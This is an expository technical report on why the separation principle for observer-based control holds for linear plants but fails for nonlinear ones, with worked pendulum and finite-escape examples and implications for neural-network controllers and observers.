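# Why nonlinear control has no general separation principle, and what that means for learned controllers and observers

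## State feedback, observers and the separation principle for linear systems

Control theory is the study of how to make a physical system, called the plant, settle or follow a path by measuring it and acting on it in response. The plant might be a drone or a chemical reactor. Its state is the list of numbers that, given the future inputs, determines its future motion. Sensors rarely measure the whole state, so many controllers use an observer, a program that estimates the rest while the plant runs. Under the separation principle, an engineer can design the controller as if the full state were available, design the observer without considering the controller, and connect the two to get a stable loop. This is a theorem with a short proof for linear plants, but it fails in general for nonlinear ones. The controllers and observers that people now train as neural networks are usually nonlinear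 even when the plant is linear.

### A pendulum with one sensor

Take a rigid pendulum with a motor at its pivot, and the task of balancing it upright. Write φ for its angle from the upright position and u, the control input, for the motor's torque. In units that make the gravity and inertia coefficients equal to one, and without friction, the plant is

φ̈ = sin φ + u.

The pendulum's state x consists of its angle φ and speed φ̇. Both are needed because a pendulum at rest upright and one swinging through upright have the same angle but move differently afterwards. An encoder on the shaft measures φ, but no sensor measures φ̇, so the measured output y is the angle alone. Lee (2026) describes the same situation for robot joints in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, where sensors measure the angles and software has to infer the velocities.

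Close to upright, sin φ is nearly φ, and the plant is approximately linear, with ẋ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx. The matrix A has an eigenvalue at +1, so without control the pendulum falls over. State feedback is a control law that uses the full state, here u = −Kx. With K = (2, 2) the motor applies −2φ − 2φ̇, the equation becomes φ̈ = −φ − 2φ̇, and both eigenvalues of A − BK are −1. The pendulum now returns to upright, provided the controller has the value of φ̇.

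Differentiating the encoder signal would supply a speed, along with a good deal of amplified sensor noise. An observer is the more careful route. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe it as a real-time simulation of the plant that receives the same input as the plant, plus a correction proportional to the gap between the measured output and the predicted one. The standard version, the Luenberger observer, computes its estimate x̂ from

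dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂),

where the gain L sets how hard the correction pulls. No sensor reads the speed, but a wrong speed estimate soon produces a wrong angle prediction, and the correction term then repairs both. Output feedback is control that uses only y, and the natural way to get it is to put the estimate where the state used to be: u = −Kx̂.

### What stable means

In this report, "stable" means asymptotically stable, so after a small push the state stays close to the equilibrium and eventually returns to it. A linear system is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of its matrix has negative real part. A nonlinear system usually has no formula for its solutions, and the main tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function.

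Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, introduces the idea with a pendulum that hangs downwards and has friction. Its energy changes at the rate −bθ̇², where b is the friction coefficient and θ̇ the speed. That rate is never positive, so the pendulum loses energy until it comes to rest, and the argument gets there without solving the equation of motion. A Lyapunov function generalises the energy. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory. (Energy itself only just qualifies, since its rate of change is zero at the instants when the pendulum turns round. An extra argument, LaSalle's principle, covers the gap: the pendulum cannot stay in such a state unless it is already at an equilibrium.)

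The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of initial conditions from which the system converges to it. Tedrake's example is ẋ = −x + x³. With V = ½x², the rate of change of V is −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, so every solution that starts between −1 and 1 converges to 0. When |x| > 1, the cubic term dominates and the solution diverges. From x = 2 it reaches infinity at time ½ ln(4/3), about 0.14. Control theorists call this finite escape time, and it cannot happen in a linear system with constant coefficients.

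With a control input u = −kx added to the example, so that ẋ = −x + x³ + u, the region of attraction grows to |x| < √(1 + k). Any bounded set of starting points fits inside it for some k, but no single k covers the whole line. This is semiglobal stability, meaning that for each bounded set some controller, possibly a different one for each set, brings every starting point in it to the equilibrium. Global stability requires one controller that works from everywhere, such as u = −x³ in this example. Regional stability is convergence from one given set. *New perspectives on output feedback stabilization at an unobservable target* (Brivadis, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) defines semiglobal stability for output feedback with two sets, one for the plant's initial state and one for the initial state of the dynamic controller, which in an observer-based design is the estimate. The second set is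 needed because a loop with an observer can fail from a harmless plant state if the initial estimate is bad enough.

These distinctions don't arise for linear systems. Any constant multiple of a solution is also a solution, so if all solutions that start in a small ball around the origin converge to the origin, all solutions do.

### The proof for linear plants

Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Subtract the observer's equation from the plant's. The term Bu appears in both and cancels, and since y = Cx the correction is LCe, which leaves

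ė = (A − LC)e.

The control law is u = −Kx̂ = −K(x − e), so the plant obeys

ẋ = (A − BK)x + BKe.

When x and e are stacked into one vector, the matrix of the combined system has A − BK and A − LC on its diagonal, BK in the upper right corner and zero in the lower left. The characteristic polynomial of a block-triangular matrix is the product of the characteristic polynomials of its diagonal blocks, so the loop's eigenvalues are those of A − BK together with those of A − LC. Changing one gain therefore does not move the eigenvalues set by the other. If the state feedback is stabilising and the observer converges, every eigenvalue has negative real part and the loop is stable.

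A suitable K exists when the input can influence every unstable motion of the plant (stabilisability), and a suitable L exists when the output reveals every unstable motion (detectability). If the output reveals every motion, stable or not, the pair (C, A) is observable, and the designer can place the eigenvalues of A − LC anywhere, provided complex ones come in conjugate pairs. For the pendulum, L = (8, 17) puts both eigenvalues of A − LC at −4, and the closed loop with controller and observer has eigenvalues −1, −1, −4, −4.

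If the pendulum starts at rest at φ = 0.2 with both estimates at zero, the speed estimate is correct at first but is off by about 0.29 at time 0.25, because the observer's correction for the angle error initially pushes the speed estimate away from zero. It then recovers. A convergent observer's estimates can therefore get worse before they improve. The proof still holds because the plant under feedback is a stable linear system driven by an input BKe that decays to zero.

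The proof rests on two facts. One is that the error evolves independently of x and u. Whatever the motor does, and however far the pendulum has swung, e follows the same equation. Cao and Yin (2025), in *Distributed Observer and Controller Design for Linear Systems*, trace the classical principle to the observer's full access to the input. In a network of observers where each node receives only some of the inputs, the cancellation breaks down, and the earlier work they review had to design controllers and observers together. (Their own design restores the separation with a discontinuous correction between neighbouring nodes and adaptive gains.)

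The error also enters the plant linearly, through the term BKe, which is a fixed matrix times the error and does not depend on x. In a nonlinear plant, the error can be multiplied by a power of the state, and then even an error that decays to zero can make the state diverge.

The cancellation also assumes that the observer contains the plant's exact A, B and C. Dahleh and colleagues point out that small mistakes are harmless, since eigenvalues vary continuously with the entries of a matrix, but that a mistake about the number of state variables can be much worse. Suppose gravity in the real pendulum has coefficient a while the observer still assumes 1. The error equation then gains a term (a − 1)φ, so the lower left corner of the matrix is no longer zero. The state feedback alone tolerates any a below 2, but the joined loop is unstable once a exceeds 25/17, about 1.47, as its characteristic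 polynomial shows. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for the exact model, but the joined loop does not keep the robustness of the state feedback.

The linear proof replaces the sin φ in the pendulum's equations with φ. A nonlinear loop is stable near the equilibrium if its linear approximation is stable, so the linear design still works for small enough angles and estimation errors. Dahleh and colleagues simulate this for a pendulum on a cart, with all four observer eigenvalues at −4, a start 0.2 radians from upright and initial estimates of zero. With the full nonlinear equations, the angle stays within 0.6 radians. This is reassuring for that start, but the linear proof doesn't show how small the angles and estimation errors must be.

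### Stability and optimality are separate claims

Much of the literature uses "separation principle" for a different theorem about cost. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, Gaussian white noise disturbs a linear plant and its sensors, and the designer wants to minimize the expected value of a quadratic cost on state and input. The theorem is that the best control law that uses only past measurements is u = −Kx̂, where K is the gain that would be optimal if the state were available, and x̂ is the mean of the state given the measurements, which the Kalman filter computes. Replacing the state with its estimate in an otherwise unchanged full-state law is called certainty equivalence.

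Lee's proof rewrites the expected cost as terms that no control law can affect plus the expected integral of (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx), where R is the weight on the input. The error x − x̂ has zero mean given the measurements, so the conditional expectation of the integrand is (u + Kx̂)ᵀR(u + Kx̂) plus a term that depends only on the error covariance. Choosing u = −Kx̂ makes the first term zero.

That finishes the argument only if the control law cannot change the error covariance. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) shows how often early authors assumed this without checking. A nonlinear control law makes the signals non-Gaussian, and a proof must rule out that it extracts more information from the data than a linear one could. The difficulty disappears in the usual discrete-time formulation because there is a delay between measuring and acting.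 The proof is harder in continuous time, and Georgiou and Lindquist give one for control laws under which the feedback loop has a unique solution for every noise path.

Neither theorem implies the other. The stability result holds for any stabilising K and any convergent observer, however far from optimal, and it involves no noise model. The finite-horizon optimality result does not establish convergence.

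There is also a much more general optimality result. According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), an optimal controller for a broad class of such problems splits into an estimator followed by an actuator, but the estimator must supply the whole conditional probability distribution of the state. The result therefore does not justify using a single best guess of the state in a nonlinear state feedback. Lee adds that outside the LQG setting an action may be worth taking because it makes later measurements more informative, and a controller designed for a known state does not account for this benefit. From here on, "separation principle" means the claim about stability.

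### Where a learned component can sit

A learned component is a part of the loop, most often a neural network, whose parameters are fitted to data or found by optimisation. It can replace the control law, the observer, the sensor map or the plant model, and each replacement affects a different part of the triangular argument.

The control law is the part most often learned. A network π, called a policy in machine learning, replaces −Kx̂. If the plant and observer are linear and the observer's model is exact, the estimation error e still evolves independently of the state and control input. But the control input is now π(x − e), and a small error may change it a great deal in some regions and hardly at all in others.

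In an observer, the network typically replaces the gain L. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train a controller and an observer for a pendulum with only its angle measured and a torque limit of a third of the maximum gravity torque. Their observer combines a copy of the plant equations with a network that takes the estimate and the output mismatch. They subtract the network's value at zero mismatch, so a correct estimate stays correct. Because the correction depends on the estimate as well as the mismatch, the error's evolution no longer depends on the error alone. Their policy takes both y and x̂, so it can respond differently to two real states with the same estimate. Some learned policies have no separate observer and controller, only a recurrent network with internal memory that takes in measurements and outputs torque.

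A learned sensor map turns raw data, such as a camera image, into the number that the observer treats as y. If the map is off by ν, the error equation gains a term −Lν. In the linear pendulum loop above, a camera network that always reads 0.01 radians too high leaves the pendulum leaning about 0.03 radians the other way. A constant bias shifts the resting point but does not affect stability. An error that varies with the state is worse, because it makes the equation for e depend on x.

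The remaining place for a learned network is the plant model, which engineers fit to recorded motion when they have no trustworthy equations. Any observer built on that model has the same kind of mismatch as in the gravity example, but here it varies over the state space and nobody has a formula for it.

Learned components can therefore break the triangular structure even when the plant is linear, and Brivadis and colleagues state that separate design is known to fail in general for nonlinear plants. What must a controller and an observer satisfy, beyond each being good alone, for the combined loop to be stable? From which initial conditions does the guarantee hold? How can we check that a trained network meets the requirement?

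## How a vanishing estimation error can destabilise a nonlinear loop

A nonlinear loop can be unstable even when the estimation error evolves independently of the plant state, as in the linear proof, because the error's effect on the plant now depends on that state. The example below, made up for this report, rules out other possible causes. Its state feedback stabilises the plant from every initial state, and its observer is linear, contains an exact model and converges as fast as the designer chooses.

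### A sound controller and a sound observer

The plant has three state variables:

ẋ = −x + x²(u + d), ṗ = −p + d, ḋ = −d.

The sensors measure x and p but not d, which acts on x like a disturbance that fades with time. The state feedback u = −d cancels d and leaves ẋ = −x, so x, p and d all go to zero from any initial state.

The observer has to infer d from p, whose rate of change depends on d. To avoid differentiating p, it uses an internal variable z and a gain k above 1:

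d̂ = z + (k − 1)p, ż = −d̂ − (k − 1)(d̂ − p).

Differentiate d̂ and substitute the equation for ṗ. The terms in p cancel, and the rate of change of d̂ comes out as −d̂ + (k − 1)(d − d̂). Subtracting this from ḋ = −d gives, for the error e = d − d̂,

ė = −ke.

Neither x nor u appears in it. This is the behaviour that made the linear case easy, and the rate k is free.

Now join the two by setting u = −d̂. The first equation becomes

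ẋ = −x + x²e.

The error still decays exponentially, but it enters the plant multiplied by x². If x is large, even a small e can outweigh the −x term that pulls the state back, which makes x grow further. The outcome then depends on whether e decays fast enough to stop that growth.

### Who wins the race

This equation has an exact solution. For positive x, set w = 1/x. Then ẇ = −ẋ/x² = w − e, which is linear, and its solution is

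w(t) = exp(t) · [1/x(0) − e(0)(1 − exp(−(k+1)t))/(k+1)].

The state x becomes infinite when w reaches zero. If e(0) is positive, the square bracket starts at 1/x(0) and falls towards 1/x(0) − e(0)/(k+1), so it crosses zero exactly when

x(0)e(0) > k + 1.

The escape then happens at time −ln(1 − (k+1)/(x(0)e(0)))/(k+1). Below the threshold, x may grow at first but converges to zero. On the threshold, x grows like exp(kt) without escaping in finite time. Reversing the signs of both x and e leaves the equations unchanged, so the same results hold when both are negative. When x and e have opposite signs, the error pushes x towards zero.

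| Observer rate k | x(0)e(0) above which x escapes | Escape time at twice that product | Share of e(0) remaining at escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.277 | 66% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.063 | 53% |
| 100 | 101 | 0.0069 | 50% |

Take k = 1.5, d(0) = 1 and p(0) = z(0) = 0, so that the first estimate is zero and e(0) = 1. From x(0) = 2.4, the state climbs to 4.6 at time 0.5 and peaks at 8.6 at time 1.43. By then the error is small enough for the −x term to dominate, and x falls to 0.4 by time 5. From x(0) = 2.6, the state starts similarly, reaching 6.1 at time 0.5, but it then grows to 21 at time 1 and 66 at time 1.2, and becomes infinite at about 1.30. The error is then 14% of its initial value and still shrinking at the expected rate, so monitoring the observer alone would not reveal the instability.

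With no control (u = 0), the disturbance d enters in full and decays at rate 1. The same calculation then applies with d in place of e and k = 1, so x escapes when x(0)d(0) exceeds 2. State feedback removes this limit, and output feedback with k = 1.5 raises it to 2.5.

A faster observer has a larger k, which raises the limit of k + 1 on the product of the starting values of x and e. For any bounded set of starting values, some k keeps every product below this limit, so the loop is semiglobally stable in the sense defined earlier. No single k makes it globally stable. *A Passivity-based Nonlinear Observer and a Semi-global Separation Principle* (Shim, 2000) explains more generally that if a plant can escape in finite time, then however fast the observer is, the plant blows up from some initial state before the observer has converged.

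The phrase "starting values of x and e" also hides a catch, since e(0) can itself depend on k. The estimate starts at d̂(0) = z(0) + (k − 1)p(0). A designer who reads p first can set z(0) = −(k − 1)p(0) and begin with an estimate of zero. If z simply starts at zero, then with p(0) = −1 and d(0) = 1 the initial error equals k, and x escapes from any start above 1 + 1/k. Raising k from 1.5 to 100 then lowers the escape threshold for x(0) from 1.67 to 1.01. (This is a simple case of peaking, a large initial error that grows as the observer is made faster.)

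### The example in the literature

The equation ẋ = −x + x²e is a standard warning. Praly and Arcak (2004), in *A relaxed condition for stability of nonlinear observer-based controllers*, use it with an exponentially decaying e to show that a hypothesis of their theorem cannot be weakened. They also discuss a plant that Petar Kokotović published in 1992:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂x₁² + u, ẋ₂ = −x₂ + x₁², y = x₁.

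The state feedback u = −x₂x₁² globally stabilises the plant. The observer for x₂ is a copy of the second equation driven by the measurement, so its error obeys ė = −e. When the feedback uses the estimate instead of x₂, the first equation becomes ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁²e. This is the loop above with k = 1, so x₁ escapes to infinity in finite time whenever x₁(0)e(0) exceeds 2.

With this observer, the estimation error in Kokotović's plant converges at a fixed rate of 1, so slow convergence could explain the instability. The running example includes the extra sensor p to rule out that explanation.

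What fails in Kokotović's plant is the recipe of plugging the estimate into the state feedback, and a different output feedback does the job. Andrieu and Praly (2009), in *A unifying point of view on output feedback designs for global asymptotic stabilization*, write the plant in a slightly different form, with u − x₂ multiplying x₁², and look for a Lyapunov function for x₁, x₂ and the estimate w together. They try x₁⁴ + x₂² + (w − x₂)². Its rate of change contains a cross term 4x₁⁵(w − x₂), which is the error's push on the plant. To cancel it they change the observer from ẇ = −w + y² to

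ẇ = −w + y² − 2y⁵,

and the loop with u = w is globally stable. As an observer the new equation is worse. It no longer converges to x₂ on its own account, since the −2y⁵ term pulls w away from x₂ whenever x₁ is not zero. But it pulls in the direction that drives x₁ back towards zero, and it can do so because its designer knew how the error would act on the plant.

The running example can be repaired just as simply in the controller. Since x is measured, the controller can use u = −d̂ − x, which gives ẋ = −x − x³ + x²e. When |x| is larger than |e|, the −x³ term outweighs the error term x²e. Praly and Arcak list the 1995 textbook *Nonlinear and Adaptive Control Design*, by Krstić, Kanellakopoulos and Kokotović, among the works that modify the controller instead of plugging in the estimate. Both repairs require the designer of one part to take the other into account.

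### How strong a push is too strong

The state can also escape if the error enters as x^(1+a)·e, with any a above zero, instead of x²e. The substitution w = x^(−a) solves the equation, and a positive x escapes when x(0)^a · e(0) exceeds (k + a)/a. With a = 0.1 and k = 1.5, the threshold is 16. Because x(0) enters only through its tenth root, for e(0) = 2 the state escapes only if x(0) exceeds 8¹⁰, about a billion. The failure is still possible in principle, although no physical plant would get that far.

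When a = 0, the failure disappears. The equation ẋ = −x + xe has the solution x(t) = x(0)·exp(−t + e(0)(1 − exp(−kt))/k), which always converges to zero. If the error is positive, x can first grow in magnitude, but by a factor of at most exp(e(0)/k).

Praly and Arcak's condition explains why the state stays bounded when a decaying error e enters as xe but may not when it enters as x²e. The integral of the error over time is finite. Suppose some function V of the state does not increase when the error is zero, grows without bound as the state does, and has a rate of change that the error can raise by at most a constant times its size. Then V can rise by only a finite amount, so the state stays bounded. For xe, the function ln(1 + x²) qualifies because its slope times x never exceeds 2. For x²e, the slope of V would have to stay below M/x² for some constant M, so V could rise by no more than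 M between x = 1 and infinity and could not grow without bound.

It would be natural to conclude that linear growth is safe, but Teel and Hespanha (2004), in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, show that it isn't. (GES stands for globally exponentially stable.) Their system is

ẋ₁ = g(x₁x₂)x₁, ẋ₂ = −2x₂ + δ,

where g lies between −1 and 1. It equals −1 except when the product x₁x₂ is between 1/2 and 3/2, and it equals +1 when the product is exactly 1. So x₁ shrinks everywhere outside a band around the curve x₁x₂ = 1. With δ = 0 the product falls steadily, the state crosses the band in at most ln 3 time units, and everything decays, with a bound of 9·exp(−t) times the initial size.

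Now let δ(t) = exp(−t)/x₁(0) and x₂(0) = 1/x₁(0). Then x₂ shrinks at the same rate as x₁ grows, so their product stays at 1 and x₁ = x₁(0)·exp(t) for all t ≥ 0. The disturbance vanishes, and a large enough x₁(0) makes it arbitrarily small from the start. This happens even though no term in the system grows faster than linearly. The band gets thinner as x₁ grows, so a tiny change in x₂ flips the sign of ẋ₁.

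Teel and Hespanha apply their result to observer-based control, noting that two exponentially stable systems can have unbounded solutions when the output of the first is added to the second. They do not show that this happens for arbitrarily fast decay. As far as they knew in 2004, it was an open question whether a disturbance that decays fast enough is always harmless under linear growth.

A global Lipschitz condition does exclude their example. Under this condition, the right-hand side changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state. If the controlled plant satisfies it and the error enters the equation only as an added term, the combined system is exponentially stable.

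A neural network controller with ReLU or tanh activations is globally Lipschitz, and one can bound its Lipschitz constant. That bound limits the control error that a given estimation error can cause, but how far the control error moves the state depends on the plant. In the running example, the controller u = −d̂ has Lipschitz constant 1, yet the loop escapes because the plant multiplies the control error by x².

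### The same failure in discrete time

A neural controller usually computes a new input once per sampling period, and the programs that verify such controllers mostly work with discrete-time models. Escape in finite time cannot happen there, as long as each step maps finite numbers to finite numbers. The failure survives as divergence. Write x⁺ for the value of x at the next step, and take

x⁺ = x/2 + x²e, e⁺ = λe,

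with λ between 0 and 1. With a perfect estimate, x halves at every step. To see what the error does, follow the product r = xe, which obeys an equation of its own:

r⁺ = λr(1/2 + r).

A positive r grows if λ(1/2 + r) is above 1 and shrinks if it is below, so x diverges when

x(0)e(0) > 1/λ − 1/2

and converges to zero when the product is positive but smaller. For λ = 0.5 the threshold is 1.5. With e(0) = 1, a start at x(0) = 1.4 takes x up to about 17 at the sixth step and then back down. A start at 1.6 gives 45 after four steps, 768 after six and about 725,000 after eight, by which time the error is 0.4% of what it was. The number of digits in x roughly doubles at each step from there on, and floating-point arithmetic overflows soon afterwards.

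Discrete time adds a danger that the continuous loop does not have. An error with the opposite sign to x, which helped in continuous time, can now push x through zero in a single step and leave it with the same sign as the error. The loop therefore also diverges when x(0)e(0) is below −1/λ, which is −2 in the example. With x(0) = 3 and e(0) = −1, the next values are x(1) = −7.5 and e(1) = −0.5. Their product is 3.75, far above the positive threshold for divergence.

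*A counterexample for the global separation principle for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (Sundarapandian, 2005) gives another discrete-time loop in which an exponentially stabilising feedback can lose global stability when an exponential observer supplies the state estimate. Teel and Hespanha also give a discrete-time version of their system. Its state reaches zero in two steps without a disturbance, but a disturbance that halves at each step can make the state double at every step indefinitely.

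### When the plant also drives the error

So far the influence has run in one direction, from the error to the plant. In a general nonlinear loop it runs both ways:

ẋ = f(x, π(x − e)), ė = a(e, x, u).

The estimation error affects the plant through the control law π, possibly more strongly as x grows, and the plant's state and input affect the error through the function a. The plant and the error therefore form a feedback loop, which can be unstable even if each is stable alone and the coupling between them is mild.

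The estimation error for the pendulum in the previous section depends on the observer's model. If the observer uses the linear model, with φ in place of sin φ, the error equation gains the term sin φ − φ, which is −0.0013 at φ = 0.2 and −0.16 at φ = 1. The pendulum's swing therefore drives the error, which does not vanish while the pendulum is moving, even if the estimate starts out correct. If the observer uses the sine of its estimated angle, the extra term is sin φ − sin φ̂, which is zero when the estimate is correct.

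Since the encoder measures φ, the observer can use the sine of the measurement, which cancels the extra term exactly and makes the error equation linear. If the controller also adds −sin y to the motor torque to cancel gravity, the linear proof applies from any angle, provided the motor is strong enough. Nonlinearity in the plant is harmless when it depends only on what the sensors measure and the control input can cancel it.

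The control input can also destroy the observability of a nonlinear plant, which Shim names as one of the obstacles to separate design. If a measured output changes at the rate u·s, where s is unmeasured, the output carries information about s only while u is not zero. Once a controller brings u to rest, the observer gets no further information about s from that output.

In the running example, a small modelling error makes the estimation error depend on the state, as well as the state on the error. Suppose the true disturbance obeys ḋ = −d + εx with a small ε, but the observer uses a model fitted to data in which ḋ = −d. The state feedback u = −d still works from every initial state. But the error now obeys ė = −ke + εx, and the combined loop has new equilibria at x = ±√(k/ε), where the term εx sustains an error just large enough to hold x in place. With k = 10 and ε = 0.01, these lie at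 about ±31.6. From x(0) = 40 and a perfect initial estimate, x dips slightly, the error grows to about 0.03, and the state escapes. In the original loop, a perfect initial estimate guaranteed convergence from any x(0), but with this model error it no longer does.

The second coupling can also help. Praly and Arcak return to Kokotović's plant and keep the state feedback, but they replace the observer with one that estimates both x₁ and x₂ and corrects both with a gain proportional to y². A suitable measure U of its error then decays at the rate 1 + y²/2, which is faster when x₁ is larger. The integral of y²U over the whole run is therefore at most 2U(0). Since the error pushes on the plant in proportion to x₁² times the error, the total push is now finite, and the loop is globally stable. The loop is not globally stable with the original observer, whose error decays at a fixed rate regardless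 of the plant.

In another example from Praly and Arcak, the plant is ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = x₂ − x₂⁵ + u with x₁ measured, and the state feedback cancels x₂⁵. When the feedback uses an estimate of x₂, the cancellation leaves a remainder of roughly 5x₂⁴ times the estimation error. Praly and Arcak prove that if the error decays exponentially at a fixed rate, however fast, the state escapes to infinity in finite time from some starting points. Their observer includes a fifth-power term, so the same remainder also appears in the error equation, with a sign that shrinks the error. As x₂ grows, the error converges faster than exponentially, which prevents the escape.

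Many stability results avoid the question by assumption. *Extensions on a Certainty-Equivalence Feedback Design with a Class of Feedbacks Which Guarantee ISS* (Bürger, Raff and colleagues, 2008) writes the error dynamics as ė = a(e, x) and requires a Lyapunov function for the error that decreases at a guaranteed rate whatever x does. The error can still affect the state, but the state cannot stop the error from decaying, so the controller only has to tolerate a bounded, decaying error (the ISS of the title, input-to-state stability). Designers can often verify this requirement for an observer derived from equations. For a trained correction network, it has to hold over every state the plant may visit, and low estimation error on recorded trajectories is only weak evidence that it does.

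### What survives near the equilibrium

Separate design still works close enough to the equilibrium. This is easy to show when the controller and observer both converge exponentially and a correct estimate stays correct, so that a(0, x, u) = 0 for every x and u. Changing x while e = 0 then leaves ė at zero, so the derivative of ė with respect to x is zero when the two-way loop is linearised at the origin. The matrix of the linear approximation is therefore block-triangular, as in the linear proof, with the controlled plant in one diagonal block and the observer error in the other. Both blocks are stable, so the loop is stable for small x and e.

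Learned observers do not automatically satisfy a(0, x, u) = 0, though the neural observer of Yang, Dai and their colleagues does so by construction. Errors in the plant model or camera map break the condition. If these errors are small and do not shift the equilibrium, the linear approximation remains stable.

Vidyasagar (1980), in *On the stabilization of nonlinear systems using state detection*, studied both local and global stability and showed that designing the controller and observer separately can work without assuming linearity. According to Praly and Arcak, the global result requires restrictive growth conditions, such as a global Lipschitz bound. Without them, only the local result holds.

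For some plants, a linear approximation is not enough even locally. For these, *Separation Principle for Nonlinear Systems* (Hammami and Jerbi, 2001) uses a bilinear approximation, which keeps the products of state and input, and a bilinear observer.

The local theorem gives no lower bound on the size of the region from which the loop converges. Suppose the quadratic term of the running example has a positive coefficient c, so that the plant is ẋ = −x + cx²(u + d). With the same state feedback and observer, the joined loop is ẋ = −x + cx²e, ė = −ke. The eigenvalues of its linear approximation are −1 and −k for every c, but the escape threshold is x(0)e(0) = (k + 1)/c. The largest disc around the origin of the (x, e) plane from which every start converges therefore has radius √(2(k+1)/c). With k = 1.5, the radius is 2.2 for c = 1, 0.22 for c = 100 and 0.022 for c = 10,000. The linear approximation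 is the same in all three cases, so the radius cannot be calculated from it.

Shim objects to local design on practical grounds. An engineer usually knows the region in which the plant must operate, but learns the region of attraction only after the design is done, and it is often too small to contain the operating region.

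## Why stabilisability and observability do not guarantee global stability from measurements

Kokotović's plant and the running example can both be made globally stable from measurements, the first with a different observer and the second with an extra term in the controller. In the form of Kokotović's plant that Andrieu and Praly use, the law u = −8y⁵ gives global stability without an observer. But in *Global stabilization by output feedback*, Mazenc, Praly and Dayawansa (1994) prove that some plants cannot be globally stabilised by any continuous output feedback with finitely many internal variables, even though a state feedback stabilises them from every initial state and their output determines the state.

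### A speed that becomes infinite while the position barely moves

Their simplest plant is

ẏ₁ = y₂, ẏ₂ = y₂ⁿ + u,

where y₁ is the measured output and n is at least 3. For n = 3 one can read y₁ as a position and y₂ as a speed, with a force that pushes harder the faster the object already moves. Each half of the design is easy. The state feedback u = −y₂ⁿ − y₁ − 2y₂ cancels the power and leaves a linear system with both eigenvalues at −1. As for observability, y₂ is the derivative of the output whatever u does.

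Now set n = 3 and u = 0, and start from y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1. The solution is

y₂(t) = 1/√(1 − 2t), y₁(t) = 1 − √(1 − 2t).

The speed becomes infinite at t = 1/2, after the position has risen by only 1. A higher initial speed v shortens the escape to 1/(2v²) time units and reduces the rise in position to 1/v. At v = 100, the speed becomes infinite after 0.00005 time units, when the sensor has measured a movement of only 0.01.

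The escape at u = 0 happens without any control, so the proof must still show that no controller can prevent it. Here is a short version for n = 3. Suppose the controller has the form ẇ = φ(y₁, w), u = ϖ(y₁, w), where w is its internal state and both functions are continuous. This form covers any observer combined with any continuous control law, as well as continuous-time recurrent neural networks. Let the controller start at w = 0 with y₁ = 0. Because φ and ϖ are continuous, |φ| and |ϖ| stay below some constant M as long as |y₁| and |w| are at most 1.

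We choose the initial speed N after M is fixed. If N³ is at least 2M, the cubic term is at least twice the input, so ẏ₂ ≥ ½y₂³ and the speed becomes infinite by time 1/N². In that time the position rises by at most 2/N and w moves by at most M/N². For large N both movements are below 1, so the bound M holds until the escape. With M = 1,000, N = 40 is enough. The speed then becomes infinite within 0.000625 time units, while y₁ moves by at most 0.05 and w by at most 0.625.

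A faster observer or a stronger controller only raises M, and some larger N still makes it fail. The argument also works without an exact cubic, because the lemma that Mazenc and colleagues prove needs only upper and lower bounds on the growth of y₂, valid in some region of the measured and internal variables. A digital controller that holds u constant between updates fails for the same reason, since a trajectory that starts fast enough escapes before the second update. *Sufficient conditions for the existence of an unbounded solution* (Orsi, Praly and Mareels, 2001) later gave easily checked conditions of this kind and used them to show that certain control systems cannot be globally stabilised.

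The theorem should worry an engineer less than it first seems, because it compares controllers that have unlimited force. If a motor can supply at most 1,000 units, it cannot slow the system once the speed exceeds 10, because the cubic term is then larger than the motor's maximum force. No controller can then achieve global stability, even with perfect knowledge of the state. For any bounded set of initial states chosen beforehand, stabilisability and observability are enough for stabilisation from measurements, as Teel and Praly (1994) proved in *Global stabilizability and observability imply semi-global stabilizability by output feedback*.

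### When the output shows the escape

When the power is lowered to n = 2, the speed still becomes infinite, but now the position does too. With u = 0 and y₂(0) = 1, the speed is 1/(1 − t) and the position is −ln(1 − t). Each time the speed grows by a factor of e, the position rises by 1, so the product s = y₂·exp(−y₁) stays constant without control. With control, it obeys ṡ = exp(−y₁)u.

Andrieu and Praly use this variable to build a global output feedback:

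ẇ = y₁ − w, u = (w − 2y₁)·exp(2y₁).

The controller has one internal variable, w, which is a smoothed copy of the measured position, and it contains no estimate of the speed. To prove stability, take V = y₁² + s² + (w − y₁)². Most terms of its derivative cancel, leaving V̇ = −2(w − y₁)². V therefore can't increase, so all trajectories stay bounded. If w and y₁ stay equal, then w is constant, so y₁ is constant too, the speed is zero and u must be zero, which forces y₁ = 0. By LaSalle's principle, the system then converges to the origin from every initial state. Mazenc and colleagues had given a different stabiliser for the same plant, also with one internal variable. Both controllers contain the factor exp(2y₁), which is about 22,000 at y₁ = 5, so the global guarantee again depends on a very strong actuator.

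The limit n = 2 applies to plants whose output is one integration away from the variable that escapes. Each further integration smooths the blow-up more. For a chain of r variables with the power yᵣⁿ in the last equation, Mazenc and colleagues find that global stabilisation by output feedback is impossible when n exceeds r/(r − 1). This threshold is 1.5 for a chain of three, so even a quadratic term rules out global stabilisation, and about 1.1 for a chain of ten.

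### Assumptions that bring global stability back

Mazenc and colleagues call the missing property unboundedness observability. A plant has it if the output becomes unbounded whenever a solution under a bounded input becomes infinite in finite time. The cubic plant lacks this property, but the running example has it because the variable that escapes is x, which a sensor measures. *Forward completeness, unboundedness observability, and their Lyapunov characterizations* (Angeli and Sontag, 1999) shows how to express properties of this kind as growth inequalities on a smooth function of the state, which can be checked without solving the equations.

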